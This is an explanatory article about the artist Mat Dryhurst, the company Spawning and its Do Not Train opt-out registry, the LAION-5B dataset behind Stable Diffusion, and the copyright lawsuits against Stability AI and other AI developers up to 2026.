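# Mat Dryhurst's preference for working with AI developers over copyright litigation

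## Dryhurst, Spawning and the dispute over training data

Mat Dryhurst is a British artist, musician and technology researcher who lives in Berlin and makes most of his work with his wife, the American composer Holly Herndon. In September 2022 they and two software developers founded Spawning, a company that builds tools for artists to say whether AI developers may train on their work. The question had drawn wide public attention that summer, when image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion began turning written descriptions into pictures, often in the style of a living artist. AI models like these learn patterns from training data, which can be images, text or sound. Much of the data for the image generators came from the open web and included copyrighted work, and the developers had not asked the people who made it.

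Lawsuits followed, but Dryhurst chose to negotiate with developers. One of them, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, promised to honour artists' refusals to have their work used for training. Much of his reasoning dates from before the dispute, when he and Herndon were training their own models and had to decide whose voices to use.

### PROTO and Holly+

The couple began experimenting with neural networks around 2016. With the developer Jules LaPlace, they built Spawn, a model that ran on a gaming PC in Berlin. It sang alongside human performers on PROTO, Herndon's 2019 album, which Dryhurst co-produced. In The FADER's *How Holly Herndon and her AI baby spawned a new kind of folk music* (2019), Herndon said of the training data, "We limited it to our specific community," meaning her own voice, Dryhurst's, and a 14-piece choir of friends. They also invited strangers to sing,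 a "willing public" that Vice put at about 300 people. Exclaim! reported that the track "Evening Shades" includes the audience of a May 2018 session singing calls for Spawn to answer.

Spawn is a clear example of opt-in training, in which a developer may train on a work only if its maker has agreed. These singers had come to train the model.

Herndon cared about credit as much as permission. She told The FADER that AI publicity tends to hide the human labour behind a model, and she wanted listeners to hear the people who had done the training. She also expected a flood of automated music built on other people's work, which would bring "big issues around attribution". In Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice*, she recalled that the couple had to make a dataset anyway because commercial music generators did not yet exist. This felt natural to her, as she had never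 sampled other people's records.

With Holly+, in 2021, Herndon let other people use her data. Anyone could upload a recording to a website and get it back in a synthetic version of her voice. Under the terms reported in Vice's *Holly Herndon Deepfaked Herself Into a 'Digital Twin'*, users could release the results freely but needed permission to sell them. A group of token holders, whom Herndon meant to choose from friends, family, supporters and contributing artists, would vote on whether to grant it. The new artist would get 50 per cent of the profits, the group 40 per cent and Herndon 10 per cent. She preferred this to what she called a "defensive DRM angle", a reference to digital rights management, the software locks that publishers put on music and films.

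Copyright played little part in Holly+. Nobody can copyright a voice, as Dryhurst pointed out in a 2024 interview with Art Basel, although other laws stop people from selling a record under a famous singer's name. Herndon therefore had some legal protection when she chose to be generous with her voice. At the launch, she cited court precedents that she interpreted as giving public figures exclusive commercial rights over their vocal likeness. Illustrators have no comparable right in a drawing style, so the lessons of Holly+ may not apply to them.

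### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

The image generators of 2022 needed billions of training examples. Stable Diffusion's came from LAION-5B, a public index of captioned web images. LAION, a non-profit research group, released the index that year with funding from Stability AI and from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how volunteers built the index. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted every image with alt-text, a short description for people who cannot see the picture. They then scored each image and its text with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists agree. They discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. This removed around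 90 per cent of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion had English captions. LAION published only the captions and web addresses, so anyone who wanted to train a model had to download the pictures from the original sites, which took about a week with ten machines.

The same authors acknowledge that "individuals were not notified about the data collection." They base their case for consent on Common Crawl's compliance with robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell automated crawlers to keep out. But this gives only the site owner's permission, and an illustrator whose drawings appear on a magazine's website or a stranger's blog has no control over the file. LAION did offer a form for requesting the removal of a link. This is a simple opt-out, a rule under which a developer may train on a work unless its maker objects, but people who did not know the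 index existed could hardly object to being in it.

Schuhmann and colleagues also advised using the index only for academic research, not as the basis for finished products. Stable Diffusion's documentation included a similar warning. Even so, the model had more than a million users within two months of its release in August 2022, according to a March 2023 feature that REDEF republished.

Stable Diffusion was trained on the captioned images by adding noise to them and having a neural network estimate that noise. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the software first compresses each picture, turning an image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. It then adds random noise to the grid. The network receives the noisy grid and the caption and estimates the added noise, and the software adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the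 error. The first version went through 237,000 such steps on the English part of LAION-5B and another 194,000 on 170 million high-resolution images, with 2,048 pictures per step. To generate a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, using a user's written request in place of the caption.

Stable Diffusion is an open model. Stability AI and its academic partners let anyone download the finished parameters, so people can run the model on their own computers and adapt it without asking the developer. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was a closed model, which people could use only through the company's service.

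### Have I Been Trained

Dryhurst had seen early on how much these systems could absorb about a person. According to the REDEF feature, during the pandemic he asked CLIP for a building that looked like Holly Herndon, got a white apartment block with her fringe, and thought, "Oh dear." Herndon made a series of self-portraits with the same model. The couple also began to think about what other artists would want once they learned that something similar had happened to them.

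They launched Spawning on 14 September 2022 with Jordan Meyer and Patrick Hoepner, the founders of the software studio WolfBear. Dryhurst set out the plan that day in Input's *This couple is launching an organization to protect artists in the AI era*. Artists would record their wishes once, for or against training, through a standard called Source+, and Spawning would pass them on to every developer willing to listen. This would spare artists from "chasing individual organizations down". Input noted that American fair-use law was then widely believed to permit much of this training, while its legality in the European Union was disputed. Dryhurst said he had no interest in building tools for "DMCA takedowns and copyright hell". The DMCA is the American law under which copyright owners demand that websites remove copies of their work.

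Dryhurst worried about living artists in mid-career with a recognisable style of their own. He did not object to people asking DALL-E for a restaurant in the style of Rembrandt, who is dead and whose paintings are in the public domain. According to The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable*, Spawning likewise said on its website that its concern was "industrial-scale usage of artist training data" and that it would not go after individuals for playing with someone else's style.

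The company's first public tool was the website Have I Been Trained, where artists could search LAION-5B by name, keyword or image and see the closest matches. A photographer wrote in PetaPixel's *You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI Image Generators* (2022) that he uploaded one of his published photographs and got a 97 per cent match, then found other frames from the same shoot with a further search. Iris Luckhaus, an illustrator in Berlin, found 3,280 of her works, including early drafts she had not known were online. In a feature carried by REDEF, she said she "felt violated and terribly angry". Another woman found a photograph of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013 for her medical file.

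A match on Spawning's site showed that the index contained a link to the picture, but not that Stable Diffusion had learned from it. The site searched all 5.85 billion entries, while the model's developers had used mainly the English ones and some smaller selections. The difference hardly matters for an artist with thousands of matches, but it might for someone whose only match has a Polish or Japanese caption.

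Others had offered such a search before Spawning. LAION ran a search page with published source code, and in August 2022 the programmers Simon Willison and Andy Baio put 12 million of Stable Diffusion's training images into a searchable database, as Willison (2022) described on his blog. Spawning brought the search to working artists and let visitors mark their work as available or refuse permission. It kept the refusals in a list called the Do Not Train registry.

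All of these tools depended on LAION's decision to publish its dataset. OpenAI had not released a list of the images used to train DALL-E 2, so an illustrator who suspected that her drawings were among them could not check. Some press reports in 2022, including The Decoder's, listed DALL-E 2 among the models trained on LAION-5B, but nobody outside OpenAI could verify this without the list.

An open model does not guarantee open data. OpenAI let anyone download CLIP but kept its 400 million training images private, so an artist could run the model at home without being able to find out what it was trained on. Developers who had published their sources were the easiest to confront, and an artist who judged the industry by what she could find in a search would have thought worst of the most transparent developers.

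### The ArtReview essay

Dryhurst gave the fullest statement of his position in January 2023, in ArtReview's *AI Art and the Problem of Consent*. He starts with the term "spawning", which gave the company its name and which he and Herndon use to mean creating endless new works from training data. A person who samples a record or makes a collage combines pieces of existing works, which remain in the result. Spawning lets a machine produce any number of works in someone's style or likeness. Herndon draws a similar distinction in New Suns' *A Q&A with Holly Herndon*. She says sampling reproduces particular sounds, whereas a spawning model learns the features of a voice and can then produce any number of songs with it.

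This distinction matters because copyright is mainly a law about copies. If a producer samples two seconds of a record, a court can compare the sample with the original. If a model sings a new song in the same voice without repeating any recording, copyright law may not cover it. The distinction is less clear than the essay suggests, though, because spawning can also involve copying. CompVis acknowledged that Stable Diffusion had to some degree memorised images that appeared more than once in its training data, and the REDEF feature mentions research in which popular generators produced exact copies of copyrighted works.

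Dryhurst then rejects both of the positions he inherited, free culture (the view that people should be able to copy and rework media without asking) and "rigid IP protectionism", as "insufficient". He argues against free culture by pointing to the history of hypertext. In the 1960s Ted Nelson, who conceived the idea of hypertext, designed a publishing network called Xanadu in which every link ran in both directions. A reader could trace a quotation back to its source however many times it had been reused, and payments could follow the same path. Tim Berners-Lee took inspiration from Nelson when he invented the World Wide Web, but his links ran only one way, so a page carried no record of the pages that linked to it. Anyone could now publish and republish material with no connection to its source.

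In Dryhurst's account, the social media platforms then rewarded whoever drew the most attention to an idea over the people who had thought of it. Artists had to post for free to be seen. AI developers with enough computing power have now collected what they posted, which he calls "the revenge of free media". He admires what the developers have made but regrets that they built it on data its makers never knowingly offered for that purpose.

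He has much less to say against copyright. He writes that he does not want to "limit experimentation or enshrine outdated IP laws", but does not say which laws he means or what an updated one would contain. He does not oppose intellectual property in general. "We're not free-information ideologues," he told Art Basel in 2024, and asked for standards that take account of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current AI systems. He and Herndon call their approach "permissive IP", a phrase from their friend Jay Springett, and cite Holly+ as their example of it.

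Dryhurst also doesn't think that artists are in much danger of being replaced. He argues that people value art for social reasons, and care about who made it and what it means to follow or honour that person. He and Herndon could have generated a flawless choir, but they started a real one because they wanted people to sing together. His argument may apply more to a composer with an international audience than to an illustrator who lives on commissions. Luckhaus feared that image generators would replace human artists.

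Dryhurst wants "new protocols of consent", and he hopes the arrival of AI art will be a chance to "finally fix those damned broken links". Taken literally, the comparison with Xanadu fits the training dataset better than the generated images. Nelson's links would have connected a quotation to its source, but a picture from Stable Diffusion draws on parameters shaped by millions of images together, so it has no single source to link to. LAION-5B linked to each artist's pictures, but artists had no link back to the dataset until Have I Been Trained gave them a search page. A registry would let them record their wishes in response.

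Developers could choose whether to act on the answer, because a protocol binds only those who adopt it. The web, for example, developed without Nelson's protocol, which had attribution at its core. Dryhurst does not explain in the essay what an artist should do about a company that declines to adopt a protocol.

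## The opt-out agreement with Stability AI and its use at Hugging Face

Spawning could collect refusals from artists, but the refusals had no effect until a developer agreed to act on them. Spawning approached Stability AI first, partly because Stable Diffusion was one of the most popular image generators. Dryhurst recalled in March 2023 that he had told Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, that it would be "a very powerful gesture" to respect artists' claims before training another model. Mostaque, who had friends in common with the couple, answered with something like "Yep, that's cool."

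### The December 2022 announcement

On 14 December 2022, Spawning and Stability AI announced that artists could use Have I Been Trained to request that their work be kept out of the training data for the forthcoming Stable Diffusion 3. The announcement followed months of talks that also involved LAION. Dryhurst said in MIT Technology Review's *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* (2022) that artists had "around a couple of weeks" before training began, although the deadline later became 3 March 2023. Stability AI said that artists whose work was missing from the dataset would also be able to opt in.

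"There is no legal reason for this we believe," Mostaque wrote of the opt-out on Twitter, in a post that VentureBeat quoted. He wanted to see how models trained on different datasets would differ, and he thought most people would eventually opt in "for richer experiences". In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, which it sent to the US House of Representatives in May 2023, Stability AI described training as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but still promised to honour opt-outs.

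Dryhurst had practical reasons for working with a voluntary promise. He told VentureBeat that he did not expect complete enforcement, since "technically anyone could scrape the web". But he thought most people would use "a few models from large organizations", and he saw no reason for those organisations to reject a list of opt-outs that someone else had compiled.

Stable Diffusion's wide use gives this some support. Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, wrote in his late-2023 *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that the company's image models were used to make up to 80 per cent of all AI-generated pictures. However, many of those pictures presumably came from copies that people ran or adapted themselves. A new version trained on different data would not change those copies.

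Dryhurst also credited Stability AI and LAION with being "transparent about data from the beginning", which he said might be why they got "disproportionate scrutiny". He hoped Spawning's service could supplement the law, or make up for its absence, until governments or the industry settled on clear rules for AI and art.

He was more candid about the politics in a March 2023 interview with Document Journal. Artists had "no choice but to be pragmatic", he said, because the meetings about where to build AI into other products "have already happened". He divided the people fighting over artists' data into three camps. One was the abolitionists, and he suggested that the illustrator Karla Ortiz, who was suing Stability AI, might belong to it. Another wanted a standard payment for every artist, on the model of Spotify. He and Herndon belonged to a "self-determination camp", which wanted each artist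 to decide what happened to their own work, including its price. The opt-out gave artists only part of this, because they could refuse but not set a price.

### How a refusal reached the developer

Spawning designed its registry around the way developers collect the pictures listed in LAION-5B. The company's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that a developer's software works down the list of web addresses and downloads each picture directly from the server that stores it. The software skips the web page on which the picture appears and would not usually read the site's robots.txt file. Checking that file for a billion pictures would add a great deal of time and cost.

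Spawning therefore attached each refusal to the web address of a single picture. An artist found the picture on Have I Been Trained and marked it, and Spawning added its address to the Do Not Train registry. Before training a model, a developer could fetch the refusals in large batches through Spawning's API, which lets one program request data from another, and leave those pictures out. Spawning also wrote a software package, datadiligence, that checked for refusals during the download and recognised several other kinds of machine-readable refusal. Checking during the download mattered because artists could change their minds after someone had compiled the dataset.

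The method's weakness is that one drawing can appear at many web addresses, and the artist has to find and refuse every copy. Spawning acknowledged that there was no effective way to say "never use any image that looks exactly like this one". Mostaque had raised a similar difficulty in December, when he asked what should happen to an artist's image on a news site.

The first version was also laborious and easy to abuse. For Ars Technica's *Stability AI plans to let artists opt out of Stable Diffusion 3* (2022), a reporter uploaded a flyer for the arcade game Pong, which the magazine did not own, and opted out several matching pictures without having to prove anything. Pictures could only be opted out one at a time, each with a separate click. Spawning later said that it reviewed every claim by hand and charged nothing for the service, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million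 images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. It eventually added a browser extension and a way to opt out a whole web domain.

### Who opted out

By the deadline Spawning had about 80 million opt-outs, which it called "a significant precedent". The Decoder calculated that this was around 3 per cent of the more than two billion images Stable Diffusion had been trained on. The European think tank Open Future reported in *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) that people had opted out a little over 40,000 artworks through Have I Been Trained, while more than 79 million opt-outs came through platforms such as the portfolio site ArtStation and large rights holders such as the picture library Shutterstock.

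Accounts differ on what the 40,000 were. One press report that month gave the figure as 40,000 artists, and Hugging Face's *Consent by Design* (2025) has the ambiguous phrase "~40,000 from individual artists". They were almost certainly artworks. Open Future took its figures from Spawning's announcement and described the 79 million as the rest of a total counted in artworks, which makes sense only if the 40,000 were artworks too. The Decoder likewise wrote of 40,000 requests. The Berlin illustrator Iris Luckhaus had found 3,280 of her pictures in the index, so a dozen people with as many matches could have accounted for the whole number. Nobody has published a count of the artists.

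The larger figure is also weak evidence of what artists wanted, because some platforms had let their users choose while others had excluded everything by default, and the published totals do not separate the two. By August 2023 the number had doubled. In *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks*, Brooks (2023) told the Senate that Stability AI would honour over 160 million opt-out requests in its upcoming training, but he did not say who had made them.

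### Objections to opt-out

Karla Ortiz objected to the plan as soon as it came out. She told MIT Technology Review that under an opt-out "every single artist in the world is automatically opted in". She wanted Stability AI to destroy its dataset and every model trained on it. Ars Technica reported that others pointed out on social media that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, requires active consent. That law covers personal data, so it is more relevant to the woman who found her medical photograph in LAION-5B than to an illustrator who found her drawings there.

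Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, estimated what opting out would cost artists in AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*. If artists removed 100 million images, about 5 per cent of the training data, at one minute per image, the work would take almost 1.7 million hours. At $15 an hour, that would amount to $25 million in unpaid labour, about a quarter of the money Stability AI had raised. Kapoor and Narayanan blamed the AI developers for this, not the artists who had made the tool.

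Artists did far less work than that. At the same rates, the 40,000 images opted out by hand come to about 670 hours, or $10,000. The companies that opted work out in bulk saved artists a lot of manual work, and Spawning's later tools would have saved them more. But the low figure also means that few artists went through the process, and the work of those who didn't remained in the training data unless a platform had opted it out for them. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded from the count that individuals could not solve the problem and that artists needed collective action and new laws.

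Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who led Stability AI's audio team until 2023, resigned over the company's use of copyrighted work without permission. He told The Guardian that "even the most well-run opt-out schemes get missed by most people" (quoted in Akers, 2024, *Artists Amoako Boafo, Hans Haacke and Deborah Butterfield among thousands to sign*). Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, notes that when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10 per cent did. Yet in a survey of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95 per cent said that AI developers must ask permission first. This gap may mean that many AudioSparx members missed the opt-out, but the two groups were different and some members may have been happy with the deal.

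*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) provides better evidence on how much depends on the default. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found that between 0.7 and 3.8 per cent of each country's sites carried a refusal of AI training. When a web platform or hosting company refused by default for its customers, 60 to 95 per cent of its sites carried the refusal, compared with at most 2.1 per cent when the owner had to switch it on. Most of these owners aren't artists, and some may not mind AI training, but the gap is hard to explain by the owners' wishes alone. Lawenda calls a refusal that a company sets for its users "delegated consent", a term that also fits any of Spawning's 79 million that a platform had excluded by default.

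Newton-Rex also objects that an opt-out doesn't change models that have already been trained. No company that introduced an opt-out had retrained its existing models without the refused works, and nobody can recall an open model after its release. This is a particularly serious problem for an agreement with Stability AI. An artist who met the March 2023 deadline could hope to stay out of Stable Diffusion 3, but anyone with a copy of the first version could still use it to imitate her.

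Spawning answered its critics mainly by citing European law. Kapoor and Narayanan had written that developers were not legally required to respect opt-outs, and they updated their article after Spawning's founders pointed them to the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 of the directive permits text and data mining (the automated analysis of digital material) on any work the developer can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out in an appropriate manner, such as a machine-readable notice for work published online. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for research even if the rights holder objects. The EU's 2024 AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4.

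This weakens Mostaque's claim that he had no legal reason to act, at least for training in Europe. Stability AI itself later cited the rule when Brooks told the Senate that European rights holders needed machine-readable opt-outs to exercise their rights. Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* said that the company's registry met the requirements of every member state. But it acknowledged that courts still had to interpret the directive, that its reach outside Europe was uncertain, and that some people doubted whether the exception covered generative AI. If the exception doesn't cover it, developers may need permission for each work, which is what critics of opt-out want. If it does, artists still have to learn about the rule and act on it, so European law answers the complaint that opt-outs are voluntary but leaves artists with the burden that Kapoor and Narayanan identified.

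The American software artist Kyle McDonald rejected the appeal to realism. In a statement HOLO quoted around March 2024, he said artists were not there to be reasonable or "to cater to regulatory appetites". He said they should stand for opt-in, and if they got only opt-out, "at least we tried". His disagreement with Dryhurst was partly about tactics. Stability AI had planned to start training within weeks of the announcement, so artists who held out for opt-in risked having every picture used again. But Dryhurst also wanted the deal to set a precedent, which might make it easier for other companies to refuse anything stronger than opt-out.

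Neil Turkewitz, a copyright activist, took a position between them. On Twitter, he praised Spawning's work but called it "a step towards accountability and not the destination". Luckhaus also wanted regulation, but in the meantime she was grateful to Spawning because nobody else had offered her a concrete way to protect her pictures.

### Stable Diffusion 3, Hugging Face and other developers

Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion 3 in February 2024. Soon afterwards, Spawning wrote that the company had kept its promise and had removed the images in the Do Not Train registry from the training data for this model and for another called Stable Cascade. Mostaque said on Twitter that the dataset fully respected opt-outs, according to a post in the forum thread *AI is stealing writers’ words and jobs…*.

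Outsiders have not been able to confirm this. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the technical paper on Stable Diffusion 3, lists filters for sexual content, unattractive pictures and duplicates, but not for opt-outs. The omission proves little, since the company could have removed the opted-out addresses before it downloaded anything. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how much developers disclose, found that even a later release, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, had no published training code and a model card that mostly covers how to run it. To settle the matter, someone would need to compare the final list of training images with the registry. Stability AI probably removed at least some of the opted-out works, since both parties said so, but how many cannot be established.

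It is also unclear what Hugging Face did. Spawning named it as a partner in early 2024, and Hugging Face's *Consent by Design* describes Spawning's API as "currently implemented on Hugging Face's ecosystem", but neither explains what the company built. Other people compile and download the datasets on its site, so Hugging Face could use the API to warn them about opted-out works without removing anything. Neither account gives evidence that it deleted such works from a dataset or kept them out of a model.

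The same article describes two other opt-outs on the site in much more detail. Programmers can search The Stack, a 67-terabyte collection of computer code, for their own projects and ask its creators to leave them out of future versions. The team behind FineWeb, a large collection of web text, has a removal form and has acted on numerous requests. In both cases the people who receive a request also control the dataset, whereas Spawning could only pass requests on.

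It is also unclear whether LAION agreed to remove opted-out images from future datasets. It had not formally agreed by March 2023, but *U Can't Gen This?* (2024), a survey of ways to protect creative work from AI training, says that it had. LAION may have agreed between those dates. One of its founders, Christoph Schuhmann, told CNN in 2022 that opting out was useless unless the whole industry took part.

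The industry did not adopt Spawning's registry as a common standard. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their article, OpenAI, Google and Midjourney offered artists no opt-out. Spawning later reported that Google and Meta had begun setting up their own systems, which would require artists to register with each company separately, a burden Dryhurst had founded Spawning to spare them. It cannot be established whether any large developer other than Stability AI has removed works opted out through the registry from its training data.

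### The registry in 2026

The status of the Do Not Train registry was uncertain by 2026. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, an entry in an online catalogue of data-licensing projects, describes it as a work in progress with its public site under maintenance, and lists a face-search feature from September 2025 as the latest update. A companion entry, *Spawning Data Diligence*, describes the software for developers as live, with its latest release in October 2024. The registry entry dates from spring 2026 at the latest, and it is unclear whether the site has since returned, how many refusals the registry now holds, or whether any developer still consults it.

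Meanwhile, other ways of refusing have become far more common. In the October 2026 crawl, Lawenda found that more than 93 per cent of the opt-outs in each country relied mainly on lines in a robots.txt file. Refusals written only in ordinary language, including those in the separate ai.txt file that Spawning had proposed, made up less than 2.5 per cent of opt-outs outside Slovakia. In Slovakia the share was 4.5 per cent because one vendor had put an ai.txt file on many sites. A robots.txt file still does not cover pictures on other people's websites.

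## The lawsuits against Stability AI and the argument that copyright favours large companies

The opt-out agreement of December 2022 came before the lawsuits, so Dryhurst was not rejecting an existing suit when he negotiated with Stability AI. On 13 January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz brought the first copyright class action against image-generation companies, suing Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt in California. Getty Images, one of the world's largest picture libraries, announced a claim against Stability AI later that month and filed a second suit in the United States on 3 February. Dryhurst could have supported one of these suits, but Spawning kept collecting opt-outs until the March deadline.

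### What the artists and Getty wanted

The artists objected that developers had trained on their work with "no consent, no credit, and no compensation", as one of their lawyers wrote on the day of the filing (Butterick, 2023, *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion*). They sued on behalf of thousands, possibly millions, of others in the same position. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, they alleged copyright infringement, unfair competition and violations of their right of publicity, which limits the commercial use of a person's identity. They also accused DeviantArt of breaking its own privacy policies.

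Butterick called Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool". He argued that the model stores compressed copies of its training images, much as an MP3 file stores a song, and recombines them on request. If so, every picture it generates derives from the artists' work, even if it resembles none of their images, and competes with that work for buyers.

Dryhurst's ArtReview essay, published the same month, distinguished AI training from collage. The artists' lawyers had good reason to equate the two, because copyright law is much easier to apply to a collage.

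Getty had a different grievance. It already sold licences for AI training, and it said that Stability AI "chose to ignore viable licensing options", as quoted in Artnet News' *Getty Images Is Suing the Company Behind Stable Diffusion*. Its American complaint covered more than 12 million images, according to Akin's *Getty Images, Inc. Files Suit Against Stability AI Over IP Infringement* (2023). Getty also alleged in the complaint that some of the pictures the model generated reproduced Getty's watermark.

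The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records Getty's position that its claim was no threat to the AI industry, but that unlicensed use would be an "existential threat" to creative industries. Ortiz had asked Stability AI to destroy its dataset and models. Getty, by contrast, was selling the pictures that Stability AI had taken for free, and it soon had a competing product. The judgment describes this product, an image generator that Getty launched in 2023 with the chip company NVIDIA and that was trained only on pictures Getty had the right to use.

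### Dryhurst's remarks on Getty and copyright

In March 2023 Dryhurst suggested that Ortiz might be in the abolitionist camp in the dispute over artists' data. His more pointed remarks about copyright come from 2025 and 2026, so they are weak evidence of what he thought when he made the agreement.

In late 2025 he complained to Mackay, in *Artificial Means Human-made*, that progressive opinion had "completely flipped". He said that defending copyright would have been controversial among progressives ten years earlier, but now "allegedly we should all be supporting Getty images", which he found "just absurd". He did not mention Getty's lawsuit, and gave the remark as an example of how people lose hold of their principles in a moral panic.

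The change is less absurd than he suggests. Many people disliked copyright because large companies used it against individuals, and they can side with an illustrator against an AI developer for the same reason. The charge of inconsistency is stronger against someone who supports Getty, because Getty is itself a large company. It often buys the rights to photographs outright or takes a perpetual exclusive licence, so the photographers would not necessarily benefit if Getty won.

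Dryhurst also told Mackay that he disliked a renewed individualism "that wants to say 'this is my picture and my picture's really special'". He thought people were special "in aggregate" but not individually, which is quite different from the self-determination he had argued for in 2023. A copyright claim requires a particular work with a particular owner, so it has little appeal for someone who values what everyone contributes together.

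In a 2026 interview with Meier, in *Who Shapes Culture?*, for the magazine SLEEK, he said it was "a contradiction" that many of the people most worried about authoritarian AI now supported strict copyright rules under which "only a handful of companies" could build or offer AI models. He did not think the people running Anthropic, OpenAI or Google were authoritarians, but he said concentrating so much power was risky whatever their intentions. His remedy was competent government and open, decentralised models, which he and Herndon had supported for ten years.

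### The entrenchment argument

The remark to SLEEK gives the conclusion of an argument without the steps. Spelled out, the entrenchment argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable model needs far more training data than most developers could make or commission, and much of what is available is under copyright.
2. If the law requires permission, a developer must buy licences before training or risk paying damages afterwards.
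3. Only a few companies can afford this, or already own enough material to avoid it.
4. Developers of open models are worst placed, because they give away the product that would have to pay for the licences.
5. The resulting concentration of power is worse for artists and the public than training without permission.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, also argues that requiring permission would limit competition to companies that have their own data or the money to buy access to it. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee has made another version of this argument.

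Butterick, a lawyer for the artists, estimated that damages of just $1 an image would come to about $5 billion. That is about fifty times the $101 million that Stability AI raised in October 2022. Damages on this scale might therefore favour large companies such as Google, which could pay a sum that a start-up could not.

But Butterick chose $1 to show the scale of the alleged wrong, and nobody had offered it as the price of a licence. At two cents an image, the same five billion pictures would have cost about $100 million, and a developer could have chosen to license fewer. Even that would have used up the whole funding round, but a well-funded start-up could negotiate over such a price. Stability AI's founder, Mostaque, seems to have expected licensing of this kind, since Butterick quotes his forecast that future models "will be fully licensed". The company later licensed music from the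 AudioSparx library, which shows that a developer of its size could get permission for at least some kinds of training data.

The cost of finding copyright owners may be a bigger obstacle than the price of licences. Getty can license millions of pictures in one contract, but a developer would have to find and ask an illustrator with 3,000 drawings separately. A developer with little money would probably deal with a few big libraries and leave everyone else out. Strict copyright could then favour large companies, both as buyers and as sellers, while independent artists might receive very little. Advocates of opt-in could accept this result, since the work of the artists left out would at least not be in the training data.

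### What the courts have decided

Nearly four years after the first suits, no court has ruled on whether Stability AI broke the law by training Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the artists' main copyright claims go forward. The NYU Journal of Intellectual Property & Entertainment Law reported that he found it plausible that the model itself was an infringing copy, but said this depended on whether it contained the artists' works in some form. In September 2026 he postponed the hearing on that question, and on whether the case can proceed as a class action, to 29 September 2027. There is no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

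Getty's London case went to trial in June 2025. Before the trial ended, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and its claim about the pictures the model generated because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them. Its remaining copyright claim was about imports. Under British law, an imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, and Getty argued that this covered Stable Diffusion.

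Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument in November 2025. IPWatchdog's *Mixed UK High Court Ruling Fails to Answer Fundamental Questions* (2025) quotes her holding that a model which "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" is not an infringing copy. Getty had not claimed that the model contained its pictures, so the ruling does not address Butterick's theory that it does. Getty won only on trade marks, over watermarks the model had generated, and the judge called these findings "extremely limited in scope".

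She gave Getty permission to appeal the following month, because the point was new and reasonable lawyers might disagree about it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty's American case, now in San Francisco, is set for trial in January 2028.

One part of the London judgment supports the argument that copyright favours large companies more than any price for data does. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* explains that the judge treated offering a model's parameters for download in Britain as importing the model. She did not treat online access through Stability AI's DreamStudio service the same way. If Getty wins its appeal, a foreign developer could be liable for sharing an open model with British users, the kind of release Dryhurst wants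 to encourage. The owner of a closed model trained on the same pictures might avoid liability by keeping it on servers abroad.

American courts have so far ruled more favourably for developers of generative AI. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic had made fair use of copyrighted books when it trained its Claude models on them. However, he found that it "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library" (quoted in BakerHostetler, *Bartz v. Anthropic*). He left the piracy claim for trial and certified a class of authors, and later that year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with them (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*).

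Anthropic had already won the part of the case about training. It settled because it had downloaded pirated books and kept them, which a smaller developer could avoid doing. So although the settlement was about fifteen times what Stability AI raised in 2022, it doesn't prove that only large companies can afford copyright law, and it is little help in estimating what licences would cost if training did require them.

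Meta also won a case against a group of authors, although the court doubted that companies could easily justify copying books without permission to build a highly valuable commercial product. According to Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, the result depended on the evidence in that case and was not a general approval of AI training.

The clearest example of a large company using copyright to beat a small one is the lawsuit by the information company Thomson Reuters against Ross, a former rival in legal research that had used its material to train an AI search tool. An appeals court upheld a ruling for Thomson Reuters in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross was already defunct. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May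 Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says that lawyers expect others to try the court's reasoning in generative AI cases soon.

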